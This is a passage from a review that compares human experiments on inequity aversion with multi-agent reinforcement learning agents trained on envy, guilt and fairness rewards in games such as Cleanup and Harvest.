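| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Defect on a cooperator | β < 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

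In the public goods game, the model gets the total nearly right and the people mostly wrong. It predicts 20 free riders and there were 17, but 13 of the 20 students who should have given nothing gave something. The third row is the reverse. Far more students defected than the model predicts, but β does give some indication of who they were. (The predictions in the first two rows are minimums, because students above the guilt threshold in the public goods game, or below it in the ultimatum game, could make the same decision if they held certain beliefs about the other player.)

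The students' behavior was not random, since about a third were either cooperative in all four decisions that Blanco and colleagues compared or uncooperative in all four. Those who cooperated as first movers were more likely to cooperate as second movers, which is hard to explain with inequity aversion. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be like themselves, so someone who would return cooperation expects others to return it too.

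An agent with a fixed α and β in its reward values a given gap the same way in every game, so these failures do not count against the model's predictions for such agents. But they mean that a population of agents built from people's measured α and β could match a group's average behavior in one game without matching the behavior of any person in the group.

### Were the 1999 parameters chosen to fit?

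In 2010, the economists Binmore and Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the values in their 1999 distribution to fit the results it was supposed to explain. Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism was unsubstantiated. The choice of β = 0.6, on which the prediction of cooperation under punishment depends, gives the critics some support.

The experiment by Blanco and colleagues provides an independent check on the 1999 distribution. Of the students in it, 31%, 33%, 23% and 13% have values of α in the four ranges behind that distribution, close to the assumed 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The fit for β is worse, with 56% of the students at 0.5 or above instead of 40%. The distribution also assumes that α and β are perfectly correlated, but the correlation among the students was −0.03.

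That assumption strongly affects the prediction for the public goods game with punishment. An enforcer needs both envy (α) and guilt (β), and under perfect correlation the most envious people also have the most guilt. If α and β are instead independent, with the same share of people at each value, the share of groups of four that meet the model's condition for enforcement falls from 61.1% to about 24%. The prediction for the game without punishment stays at 2.56% because it depends only on β.

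So the critics seem to be right about the numbers. The model still predicts much more cooperation with punishment than without it, but its prediction is no longer close to the laboratory result, in which roughly 80% of people contributed everything.

### Preference types

An average can also hide distinct groups. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) gave 174 students in Zurich 117 choices between two divisions of money, then repeated this three months later. In 78 of the choices, the other player had first made a kind or unkind move. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the 160 students with reasonably consistent choices into types, without assuming in advance what the types would be like.

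Bruhin and colleagues found three types of students. Strong altruists, 35% to 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when they were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind. Moderate altruists, about half, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth or so disliked being behind and otherwise behaved selfishly. Bruhin and colleagues write that these students would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone ahead of them, but the α of 0.44 that Nunnari and Pozzi quote for this type implies only about 30 cents. No type was purely selfish, and none disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind.

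In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, altruists have a negative α, because they gain utility when someone ahead of them earns more. The average α across the three types is −0.04. If every agent had that average, none would be envious, although a minority of the students clearly were. That minority would not make good enforcers, because they showed no significant guilt and so, in the model, have no reason to contribute.

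Three months later, 76% of the students were still in the same type. The envious type was the least stable, as only 57% of the students in it in the second session had been in it in the first. In a new set of trust games, the types raised the explained share of the variation in behaviour from 6% to 35%. Adding a separate estimate for each student raised it only to 37%. The envious students were again the exception, as they often repaid trust when it cost them little, although their estimated preferences implied that they never would.

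Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 members of the general public in Switzerland, 467 of whom took part in both 2017 and 2020. In each of twelve situations, participants picked one of seven ways to divide money with a stranger. They could pay to raise the stranger's payoff in some situations and to lower it in others.

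A clustering method again produced three types, but not the same three:

| Type | Share of participants | Pays to help those behind | Pays to lower those ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 45–53% | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | 30–42% | Yes | No |
| Mostly selfish | 10–24% | No | No |

The same types appeared in all the samples and in both years. Estimates based on the three types predicted people's exact choices in new situations 67% to 73% of the time, about as often as separate estimates for each person did. A standard machine-learning method trained on the same choices was right 28% to 33% of the time.

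Inequality-averse people, the largest type, are almost absent among students. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, compared 815 Swiss residents with 65 students from Zurich. This type made up 51% of the residents, but the students divided into two other types, selfish (55%) and altruistic. Only one student usually chose equality both when it meant helping the other person and when it meant harming them. Epper and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to age and education. Since most of the studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis used students, its averages may understate how much the general public dislikes inequality.

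The inequality-averse type may also be large because the equal division was always the middle of the seven options, so someone who habitually picked the middle one would look inequality-averse. This might account for some of the people in that type, though probably not for half the population.

If these results are roughly right, a human population is stratified by objectives before its members interact, so a population of agents that all have the same α and β would be a poor model of it, whatever the two parameters' values.

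### Efficiency, the worst off and reciprocity

People may help someone poorer than themselves because they are averse to inequity, because they want to raise the total payoff (which economists call a concern for efficiency), or because they want to help whoever has least. Suppose three people have 10, 6 and 2, and the one in the middle can raise the poorest from 2 to 4 at no cost. All three motives favour doing so. If the person in the middle can instead raise the richest from 10 to 14, someone averse to inequity refuses, someone who cares about efficiency accepts, and someone who cares only about the worst off is indifferent.

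Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, used choices of this kind to separate the motives. A combination of efficiency, help for the worst off and self-interest explained most of their data, and inequity aversion did not. The Swiss results suggest that people's motives depend on who takes part. Students behave much as Engelmann and Strobel describe, while about half of the general public will pay to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead.

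Reciprocity is harder to separate from inequity aversion, because a person who behaves unkindly often also ends up with more. Bruhin and colleagues separated the two by comparing the same choice with and without an earlier move by the other player. When ahead, the average student would pay about 33 cents to give the other player a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that player had just been kind. In this experiment, the division of money mattered more than how the other player had behaved.

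The Fehr–Schmidt formula contains only payoffs, so an agent trained on it gets the same penalty whether a rival is ahead through cheating, luck or hard work. People often treat these cases differently, and Fehr and Charness review evidence on how merit and luck change what people consider a fair division.

### Public goods with and without punishment

The best-known evidence on whether groups converge comes from *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000). Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could punish each other and ten rounds without punishment. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Before any punishment, each player therefore earned 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything.

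When the same four people stayed together, they converged on opposite behaviour with and without punishment. By the final round, about half of the participants gave nothing without punishment, and about 80% gave everything with it. The same people played in both conditions, so a difference in preferences cannot explain the difference in outcomes. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, punishment still raised contributions, but participants did not settle on a common level. Whether a population becomes uniform can therefore depend on how long its members stay together.

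Punishment does not always lead to cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, people often punished others who had contributed more than they did, which discouraged contributions.

The Fehr–Schmidt model cannot explain this as status-seeking, although it looks like it. Punishing someone in this experiment cost a third of what the victim lost. Suppose a free rider is ahead of three contributors and pays 1 token to deduct 3 from one of them. The free rider's lead grows by 2 over the victim but shrinks by 1 over each of the other two, so the average lead does not change. Even an extremely negative β would not make this worthwhile. Revenge for earlier punishment is a more plausible reason, but an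 agent whose reward depends only on payoffs would have no reason to retaliate unless doing so increased its later reward.

### Markets where firms can see each other's profits

Experiments in which participants play firms partly confirm that copying the most successful rival leads to the Walrasian outcome, where nobody makes a profit. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, found that markets became more competitive when participants could see what each rival produced and earned. Knowing more about demand and costs made markets less competitive.

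*Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002) reports a less uniform pattern in markets of three firms. Participants who saw only total output ended up close to the equilibrium for selfish firms. When they could also see each rival's output and profit, some markets approached the Walrasian outcome, while in others the firms colluded by holding their output down, even though participants in both had the same information.

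These experiments were fairly short, and their length matters. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 periods. The participants did not know how profits depended on output and saw only what each firm produced and earned. Within 50 periods, they had competed away nearly all their profits. After about 100 periods, output began to fall. It continued to fall below the selfish equilibrium until the pairs were colluding almost perfectly and many of the groups of three were colluding too.

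In the 1,200-period experiment, behavior over the first 50 periods supports the theory of imitation, but behavior at the end contradicts it. Artificial agents train for far more than 1,200 periods, so the shorter experiments are weak evidence about where such agents will end up. The long experiment shows that collusion can follow cut-throat competition, but people may have reached collusion by means that a simple learning algorithm lacks, such as deliberately punishing and forgiving a rival.

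None of this proves that the participants wanted to beat their rivals, but a related experiment, in which one firm chose its output before the other, provides some evidence that participants liked being ahead. Blanco and colleagues cite it as a case where participants behaved as if they had a negative β.

### Relative pay and rankings on a fruit farm

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul conducted two studies on the effects of comparison between workers on a British fruit farm. The first, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), covers a season in which the farm changed its pay scheme. At first, a worker's pay depended on how much they picked relative to the average of their co-workers, so anyone who worked faster reduced the others' pay. Later, the farm paid each worker a rate per kilogram that did not depend on the others' output. The average worker then picked at least 50% more.

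Under relative pay, every worker was better off if they all slowed down, but each could gain by working faster. Workers held back more when more of their friends were in the group. They did so only when they could see each other, which suggests that they feared being caught working too hard and were not just being kind. The farm lost output, but for the workers this was successful cooperation in a social dilemma. In a market, by contrast, a difference objective produces ruinous competition. A relative reward does not guarantee competition if the people or agents who receive it can watch each other and respond.

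In the second experiment, *Team Incentives* (2013), workers chose their own teams. Bandiera and colleagues first told teams how they ranked, and later added a cash prize for the most productive team. Both changes made workers more likely to choose teammates of similar ability over friends. Economic models predict such sorting among people who dislike inequality, but these workers had a simpler reason to sort, since strong workers who want to win need strong teammates.

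Rankings alone lowered average productivity by 14%, while the prize raised it by 24%. The rankings lowered productivity only among the least productive teams, and the prize raised it only among the most productive, so both widened the gap between them. The effect of the rankings would not carry over directly to trained agents. The workers received no money for a higher rank, so the rankings could affect them only because they already cared about their position or their friends. An agent would ignore a ranking that had no effect on its reward, unless it could use the information to increase that reward.

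## Simulated agents trained with inequity-averse rewards

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but an agent in Cleanup collects apples one at a time over a thousand steps and learns from its reward at every step. Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to this setting in 2018, and most later work on inequity-averse learners builds on their version.

### Comparing streams of rewards

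Comparing the agents' rewards at each separate step would be misleading. If one agent picks an apple and another picks one a moment later, each is briefly ahead and briefly behind, although they are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues instead keep a running total of each agent's recent rewards, which fades over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent *j*'s reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the fading. Agent *i* then learns from its own reward minus envy and guilt terms based on these totals:

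$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

$B_i^t$ is the average amount by which the others' totals exceed agent *i*'s, and $A_i^t$ is the average amount by which they fall short of it. Both averages include all the other agents, as in the original formula.

If γλ is 0.9 and the second apple comes one step after the first, the two agents have totals of 0.9 and 1, so the gap is only 0.1. Every agent can observe everyone's total at every step.

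Because an apple stays in the total for many steps, the same α and β have a larger effect here than in the original formula. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. With these settings, an apple adds 1 to the total at first, 0.89 one step later, 0.79 the step after that, and about 9.2 over all steps. An agent that is ahead of everyone loses β times each of these amounts, so once β is above about 0.11, the total penalty for picking an apple exceeds the apple's reward. In the original formula, this happens only when β is above 1. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

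They also tested the reward in three small games, each with two agents in separate rooms and a button that a selfish agent has no reason to press. Guilt-averse agents pressed it when it gave apples to a poorer neighbour, even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents pressed it when it removed a richer neighbour's apples.

### Cleaners and pickers in Cleanup

At the start of each episode of Cleanup, the river is slightly too dirty for apples to grow, so somebody has to clean before anyone can earn anything. Agents can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Groups of five guilt-averse agents solved the dilemma without needing fines. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high.

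The five agents specialised in different roles even though they all had the same objective. This looks more like Chicken with weak inequity aversion, where identical players take opposite roles, than like the public goods game, where they contribute equally. One likely reason is that an agent can't clean and pick at the same time, and two cleaners seem to be enough to keep the apples growing.

It is less clear whether payoffs were divided too. Hughes and colleagues plot the equality score over training but give no figures and draw no conclusion from it. They report cleaning only as a group total.

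Envy alone did not help in Cleanup, because fines discourage picking without making cleaning more attractive. A guilt-averse picker, however, can reduce its inequity penalty by cleaning, because the new apples go to the others.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) measured payoffs and labour separately in pairs of agents whose cleaning beam failed half the time. They trained ten pairs with each reward and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. In the table, a score of 0 means one agent has all the apples or does all the cleaning, and 1 means an even split.

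| Reward | Equality of payoffs | Equality of cleaning | Pairs in which both / one / neither clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 0.34 | 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 |
| Average of both agents' apples | 0.06 | 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 / 7 / 1 |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 / 1 / 0 |

Inequity aversion evened out the pair's payoffs more than their work, and the agents kept their roles as free rider and cleaner. A payoff score of 0.60 corresponds to a 70–30 split of the apples, and a cleaning score of 0.22 to an 89–11 split of the work. Wei and colleagues explain that the free rider mostly left some apples for the cleaner instead of cleaning more itself.

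The last row comes from a reward that combines altruism and fairness. An agent's utility is

$$u = \left(0.3\, x_{\text{own}}^{\,0.2} + 0.7\, x_{\text{other}}^{\,0.2}\right)^{1/0.2}$$

where the *x*'s are the rewards that each agent goes on to collect during the episode, not those it has already collected. An exponent of 1 would make this a plain weighted sum, and lower exponents penalise unequal payoffs more heavily. Even so, an agent with these settings gets a utility of 6.5 when it earns 2 and its partner earns 10, compared with 6 when both earn 6. It never benefits from a loss to its partner, so it has no envy in the Fehr–Schmidt sense.

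In further tests, Wei and colleagues found that lowering the exponent made payoffs and cleaning more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. Raising the weight on the partner increased cleaning, but at the extreme, equality in both payoffs and cleaning collapsed. The good result in the table seems to require both parts of the reward, though looking ahead may also have contributed.

Mohamed and colleagues provide more direct evidence about looking ahead. When they gave groups of five Hughes and colleagues' reward with a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating apples, as the calculation above suggests. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the use of past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

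They fixed this by adding a forecast to each running total. An agent uses its own experience to estimate how much it would go on to earn in another agent's position. It also estimates the other agent's past rewards this way instead of observing them. With this change, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group collected roughly 1,350 apples per episode, and its poorest member earned more than twice as much as under the original reward.

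Purely benevolent agents, which gain whenever the others do, collected about 1,530 apples but split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

This is the clearest case of inequity aversion making a group uniform in both payoffs and behaviour, because Mohamed and colleagues measured each agent's share of both over many episodes and eight training runs. The shares can't show whether every agent did some of each task in every episode or the agents took turns, but there were no lasting classes in either case.

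The result depends on what the agents can see. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, cooperation collapsed. The forecasts then compared positions in different parts of the map, and agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the forecast partly restored cooperation.

### Harvest and the cost of fines

In Harvest, agents again earn 1 per apple, but they need to show restraint because apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of producing a new apple if there are three or more apples within two squares. The chance is 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so if agents take every apple in a patch, none will grow back there for the rest of the episode.

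Guilt helped only slightly here, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues think the guilt signal was too noisy, because the lead changes quickly depending on how the apples are arranged. Envy helped much more, since a single envious agent among four selfish ones could keep the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much.

Fining another agent takes little enough reward from the agent that does it for this to work. Suppose an agent with α = 5 is level with three others and behind a fourth. Fining the fourth puts the agent 1 point behind each of the other three, but moves the fourth far below it. Under the reward formula, this is worthwhile once the fourth agent's lead in recent rewards exceeds about 3. The agent loses one fiftieth of what its target loses, well below the limit of 1/4 for a lone enforcer in a group of five in the Fehr–Schmidt model.

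The reward has no term for overharvesting. The fines deter it only because the agents with the highest recent totals have usually just stripped a patch.

But each fine also destroys the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation grossly inefficient because the group's total reward was far below the value of the apples it ate. In the Fehr–Schmidt model with punishment, the threat alone is enough to sustain cooperation. The simulated agents learn by trial and error, so they probably have to experience fines before they avoid them.

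If the target is also envious, a fine leaves it about 50 behind and gives it a strong motive to fire back. When Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents with this reward in a similar game, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Their combined reward averaged −1,935 per episode, equivalent to 38 successful fines and no apples. They did this poorly even with tuned weights, so the success of envy in the original Harvest experiments may not carry over to other learners or larger groups.

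Hughes and colleagues report total reward, apples eaten and the timing of the harvest in this game, but not equality or each agent's behaviour, so their results don't show whether the group became uniform. Equality might not have revealed much anyway. In Wei and colleagues' version with two agents, selfish agents had the highest payoff equality of all, 0.99, while using up nearly all the apples. (They trained each method only once in this game.)

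A large envy weight achieves less when agents cannot fine each other. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested agents with α = 5 and β = 0.05 in three such tasks. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of payoffs divided by their mean.

| Task | Selfish | Inequity-averse | Jiang and Lu's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents sharing one resource | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
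| Ten agents that grow faster as they eat | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Five agents making parts of one product | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In the first task, inequity aversion also cut the time the resource was in use from 96% to 72%. Jiang and Lu conclude that modelling envy and guilt is not effective for fairness problems. However, they copied their weights from games with fines, and the weight on guilt is very small. Their own reward penalises an agent equally for being above or below the group's average, and they combined it with a controller that switches between several policies. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence against using envy when there are no fines.

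The first task also shows that agents with identical policies can receive unequal payoffs. All four agents used the same neural network, so they had the same policy. Yet among the selfish agents, the luckiest held the resource 88% of the time and the unluckiest never held it.

### Why timing matters

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly by helping agents learn which of their actions cause harm. Overharvesting brings immediate reward, but the damage appears much later, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. An envy or guilt penalty arrives at about the same time as the harmful action, so the agent gets a signal before the damage appears.

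To test this, they delayed the penalties, which eliminated the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. If inequity aversion worked only by changing which outcomes are equilibria, a delay should not matter much, since the agents would still receive roughly the same penalties over an episode. The result suggests that a group's equilibria are a poor guide to what its members will learn. However, a delayed penalty also discourages whatever the agent is doing when it arrives, so the delay may do harm as well as remove the early warning.

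They support the argument with Schelling diagrams, which plot what a player earns by cooperating or defecting for each number of others who cooperate. In the short run a defector earns *d* and a cooperator earns less, *c*. If a share *p* of a large population cooperates, the average payoff is *d* − (*d* − *c*)*p*. Guilt then reduces a defector's utility to

$$d - \beta(d-c)p$$

and leaves a cooperator's at *c*. (Their appendix swaps the two symbols and calls the guilt weight α.) Cooperating is better when β*p* is above 1. With β = 2, for example, cooperation sustains itself once more than half the population cooperates, and below that everyone is better off defecting. Either way, the population ends up uniform in behaviour.

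Hughes and colleagues require only that the guilt weight, β, be positive. Without the running totals, the condition can hold only if β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. A smaller β can be enough with the running totals, because they multiply it by 1/(1 − γλ). For β = 0.05, γλ would have to be above 0.95.

In the model of envy, envious cooperators fine defectors more than they fine each other. A cooperator's loss from envy is α times the gap between its payoff and the average, and a defector's loss from fines is a larger multiple, *f*, of the same gap. If *p* is the share of cooperators, cooperating is better when (*f* − α)(1 − *p*) is above 1. When *f* exceeds α by 2, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. The same model therefore predicts uniform behaviour under guilt and a lasting mixture under envy.

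The guilt-averse groups in Cleanup divided into cleaners and pickers, which contradicts the first prediction. In the model, *c* and *d* stay the same however many agents cooperate, but a third or fourth cleaner probably adds little once the river is clean. The model is more useful for explaining why each preference suits a different game. Guilt needs several agents to cooperate early in training, which Hughes and colleagues say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Envy works through fines, which need early defectors to punish, so it suits Harvest rather than Cleanup.

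"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" acknowledges that its guilty agents are quite exploitable. An agent with guilt and no envy gives up its own lead but has no reason to fine a free rider, so cooperation in Cleanup required nearly all agents to be guilty.

### When the agents are not alike

Treating a high recent total as a sign of defection makes sense only if all agents have the same opportunities. Demir and colleagues show how the comparison can go wrong with a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison and one prisoner always gets five extra years for an earlier conviction. In each cell, the first number is for the prisoner without the conviction:

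| | Convicted prisoner cooperates | Convicted prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Other cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Other defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

A selfish prisoner saves one year by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both prisoners have α = 1 and β = 0.5. If both cooperate, the convicted prisoner is 5 years behind and has a utility of −11. Defecting narrows the gap to 2 years and raises its utility to −7, a gain of 4 instead of 1. The other prisoner feels guilty about its advantage and prefers to cooperate in either case. In the only equilibrium, the convicted prisoner therefore defects and the other cooperates. Inequity aversion has narrowed the payoff gap by making the two behave differently, and their total sentence is 8 years, compared with 7 if both cooperated.

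Demir and colleagues found similar problems in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Instead of issuing fines, agents could fire at each other to remove the target from the game for 25 steps. Under the standard inequity-averse reward, the low earners received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the remaining apples. Under a reward based on social value orientation with a target of 45°, both groups fired equally often, but the low earners aimed mainly at the high earners.

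The remedy has three parts. The first is to rescale each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

$$\text{rescaled total} = \frac{\text{current total} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

In the prison example, this gives both prisoners 0.67 when they both cooperate and 0.33 when they both defect, so there is no gap in either case. But rescaled gaps can't be larger than 1, so the weights must be bigger. To stop either prisoner from defecting on a cooperator, β would have to be above 1.

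The second part multiplies each agent's α and β by a factor that the researcher sets, usually higher for agents whose actions affect others more. The factors ranged from 4 to 13.5. In the third part, each agent compares itself with others using the current totals of the agents it can see and the latest estimates those agents pass on for everyone else.

The combined method worked better in all four asymmetric games that Demir and colleagues tried. In one, two agents collect red and blue coins, and each is hurt when the other takes a coin of its colour. When one agent earned three times as much per coin as the other, both learned to collect only their own colour, so their behaviour became uniform even though their payoffs per coin were unequal by design. In Harvest, agents of different types no longer differed in how often they were out of the game.

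Demir and colleagues measured returns and behaviour separately for each type, but they reported them as curves and gave no equality score. They also tested the three changes only in combination, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from rescaling and how much from the larger weights.

Rescaling could also hide the kind of stratification that inequity aversion is meant to prevent. An agent's highest total so far depends on its abilities and on what the others have left for it. Suppose a cleaner has never had a total above 2 and a picker has reached 10. When their totals are 2 and 5, their rescaled values are 1 and 0.5, so the cleaner appears to be ahead.

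Differences in how agents value apples don't always cause defection. In another test by Mohamed and colleagues, two of the five agents in Cleanup earned 2 per apple instead of 1. These two ate about as many apples as the others under every reward tested, so their payoffs were about twice as high. None of the rewards led the agents to divide the apples according to how much each agent valued them.

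### Taking the guilt weight from human data

Researchers usually choose α and β by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to estimate a guilt weight from human data. In their experiment, 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness. The weight is how much more a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

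The estimated guilt weight was 1.118. Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, with a penalty equal to this weight times the amount by which the partner's lottery payoff fell short of its expected value. The agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%. The rate was 40% with a weight of 1, 15% with a weight of 0.5, and 10% with no guilt penalty. The average difference between the two agents' rewards fell from 2.55 without the penalty to 1.55 with the estimated weight.

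The close match is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the human data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once.

This penalty also differs from the guilt parameter β. It applies when the lottery goes badly for both players, even if their payoffs are equal, but not when it goes well for both and better for the agent itself. Payoffs became more equal mainly because the agents took fewer gambles. Mehta and Shah report how often the pair chose the safe option, but not whether the two agents behaved alike.

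### Fairness without comparing individuals

A group can also pursue equality without any agent comparing its payoff with another's. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), the agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns. If three agents have returns of 10, 6 and 2, a small gain for the poorest adds five times as much to this sum as the same gain for the richest. A gain for any agent raises the sum, so the agents have no reason to lower the highest return just to reduce inequality.

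In Cleanup with seven agents, this objective led all of them to eat similar numbers of apples, about 120 in total. When the agents maximised the plain sum of returns, only two learned to harvest, the total was about 40, and the equality score was close to 0.2. The researchers measured payoffs but not each agent's share of the cleaning, so the agents may still have had different roles. They also acknowledge that apples grew back quickly enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply, which makes this test easier than the original Cleanup.

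*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, generalises the objective. Its α controls how much priority the poorest agents get and is unrelated to envy. When α is 0, the group maximises its total return. When α is 1, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, and as α rises further, only the poorest agent matters. In both Cleanup and Harvest, higher values of α generally made payoffs more equal with little or no loss of apples.

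However, training often became unstable at values above 1. At 1.5, an improvement for an agent with a return of 2 counts about eleven times as much as the same improvement for one with a return of 10. If the poorest agent is poor because it has not yet learned to play, the group's training depends on the erratic results of its worst learner.

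## Simulated populations with identical and mixed preferences

In most of the last section's experiments, every agent in a group had the same preference, so any split into cleaners and pickers arose during training. If the agents' preferences differ, the researcher has divided the population by objective before training. Training may turn that division into different behaviour and unequal payoffs, or it may create other divisions.

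### One target or many

McKee and colleagues trained populations of thirty agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. A new group of five played each episode. Every agent had a social value orientation, a target for the angle

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own recent reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the others'. If $\theta_i^*$ is the target, the agent learns from

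$$U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta_i^* - \theta_i|$$

with *w* set to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup.

If three agents receive rewards of 10, 6 and 2, their angles are 22°, 45° and 76°, so an agent with a 75° target would almost exactly meet it by receiving the lowest reward.

The formula gives odd results at the extremes. An agent with a target of 0° is on target only when the others earn nothing, so it is closer to a status seeker than to a purely selfish agent. An agent with a target of 90° is on target only when it earns nothing itself, so a group of them cannot all be on target if anyone picks an apple. The only shared target that a whole group can meet while earning something is 45°. In a group of five, for example, an agent with a target of 75° meets it with about 6% of the apples. Five such shares add up to 31%, so at least one agent must miss its target when the other 69% are picked.

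McKee and colleagues trained twelve uniform populations per game, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained eighty mixed populations, drawing agents' targets from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The mixing was mild. In a population with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, for example, nearly every agent has a target above 60°. No population combined selfish agents with altruists, as human populations do.

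| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
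| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists (90°) collected the most apples, and the few agents that specialised in taking them kept this role even as groups changed between episodes. The population clearly became stratified by both behaviour and payoffs, even though its agents had identical objectives.

The equality-seeking agents (45°) earned almost perfectly equal rewards in HarvestPatch, but collected less than half as much. In Cleanup, they and every other population averaging 45° or less earned almost nothing, so the equality scores of these populations mean little. The mixed populations averaging 75° did best in Cleanup on both measures.

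Whether agents with identical preferences take on different roles may also depend on how much work there is. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with their combination of altruism and fairness. When the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten pairs. When it always worked, both cleaned in six pairs, and only one agent cleaned in the other four. Ten pairs are too few to be sure of the difference, but it makes sense that agents are more likely to divide the labour when one can do all the cleaning.

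### Do mixed populations learn more general policies?

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn more general policies than uniform ones. Their main evidence is the median return, which is low if a few agents take most of the reward. In HarvestPatch the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it averaged 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

But the two sets of populations differ in average target as well as spread. The only average they share is 45°, where the results are similar. The returns in the table seem to be totals for all thirty agents, since they match the medians on that scale. If so, the average agent in HarvestPatch earned about 22 in the uniform 45° populations and 25 in the mixed ones, a gap of roughly one and a half standard errors. In Cleanup, agents in both earned almost nothing.

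Most of the difference in medians comes from populations that have no counterpart in the other group: the uniform altruists, whose median was low because so few of them took apples, and the mixed populations with averages of 60° and 75°. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so it is unclear whether the high returns in Cleanup came from the mixing or from the average. The average clearly matters a lot, since raising it from 45° to 75° raised the return from 6 to 1,939.

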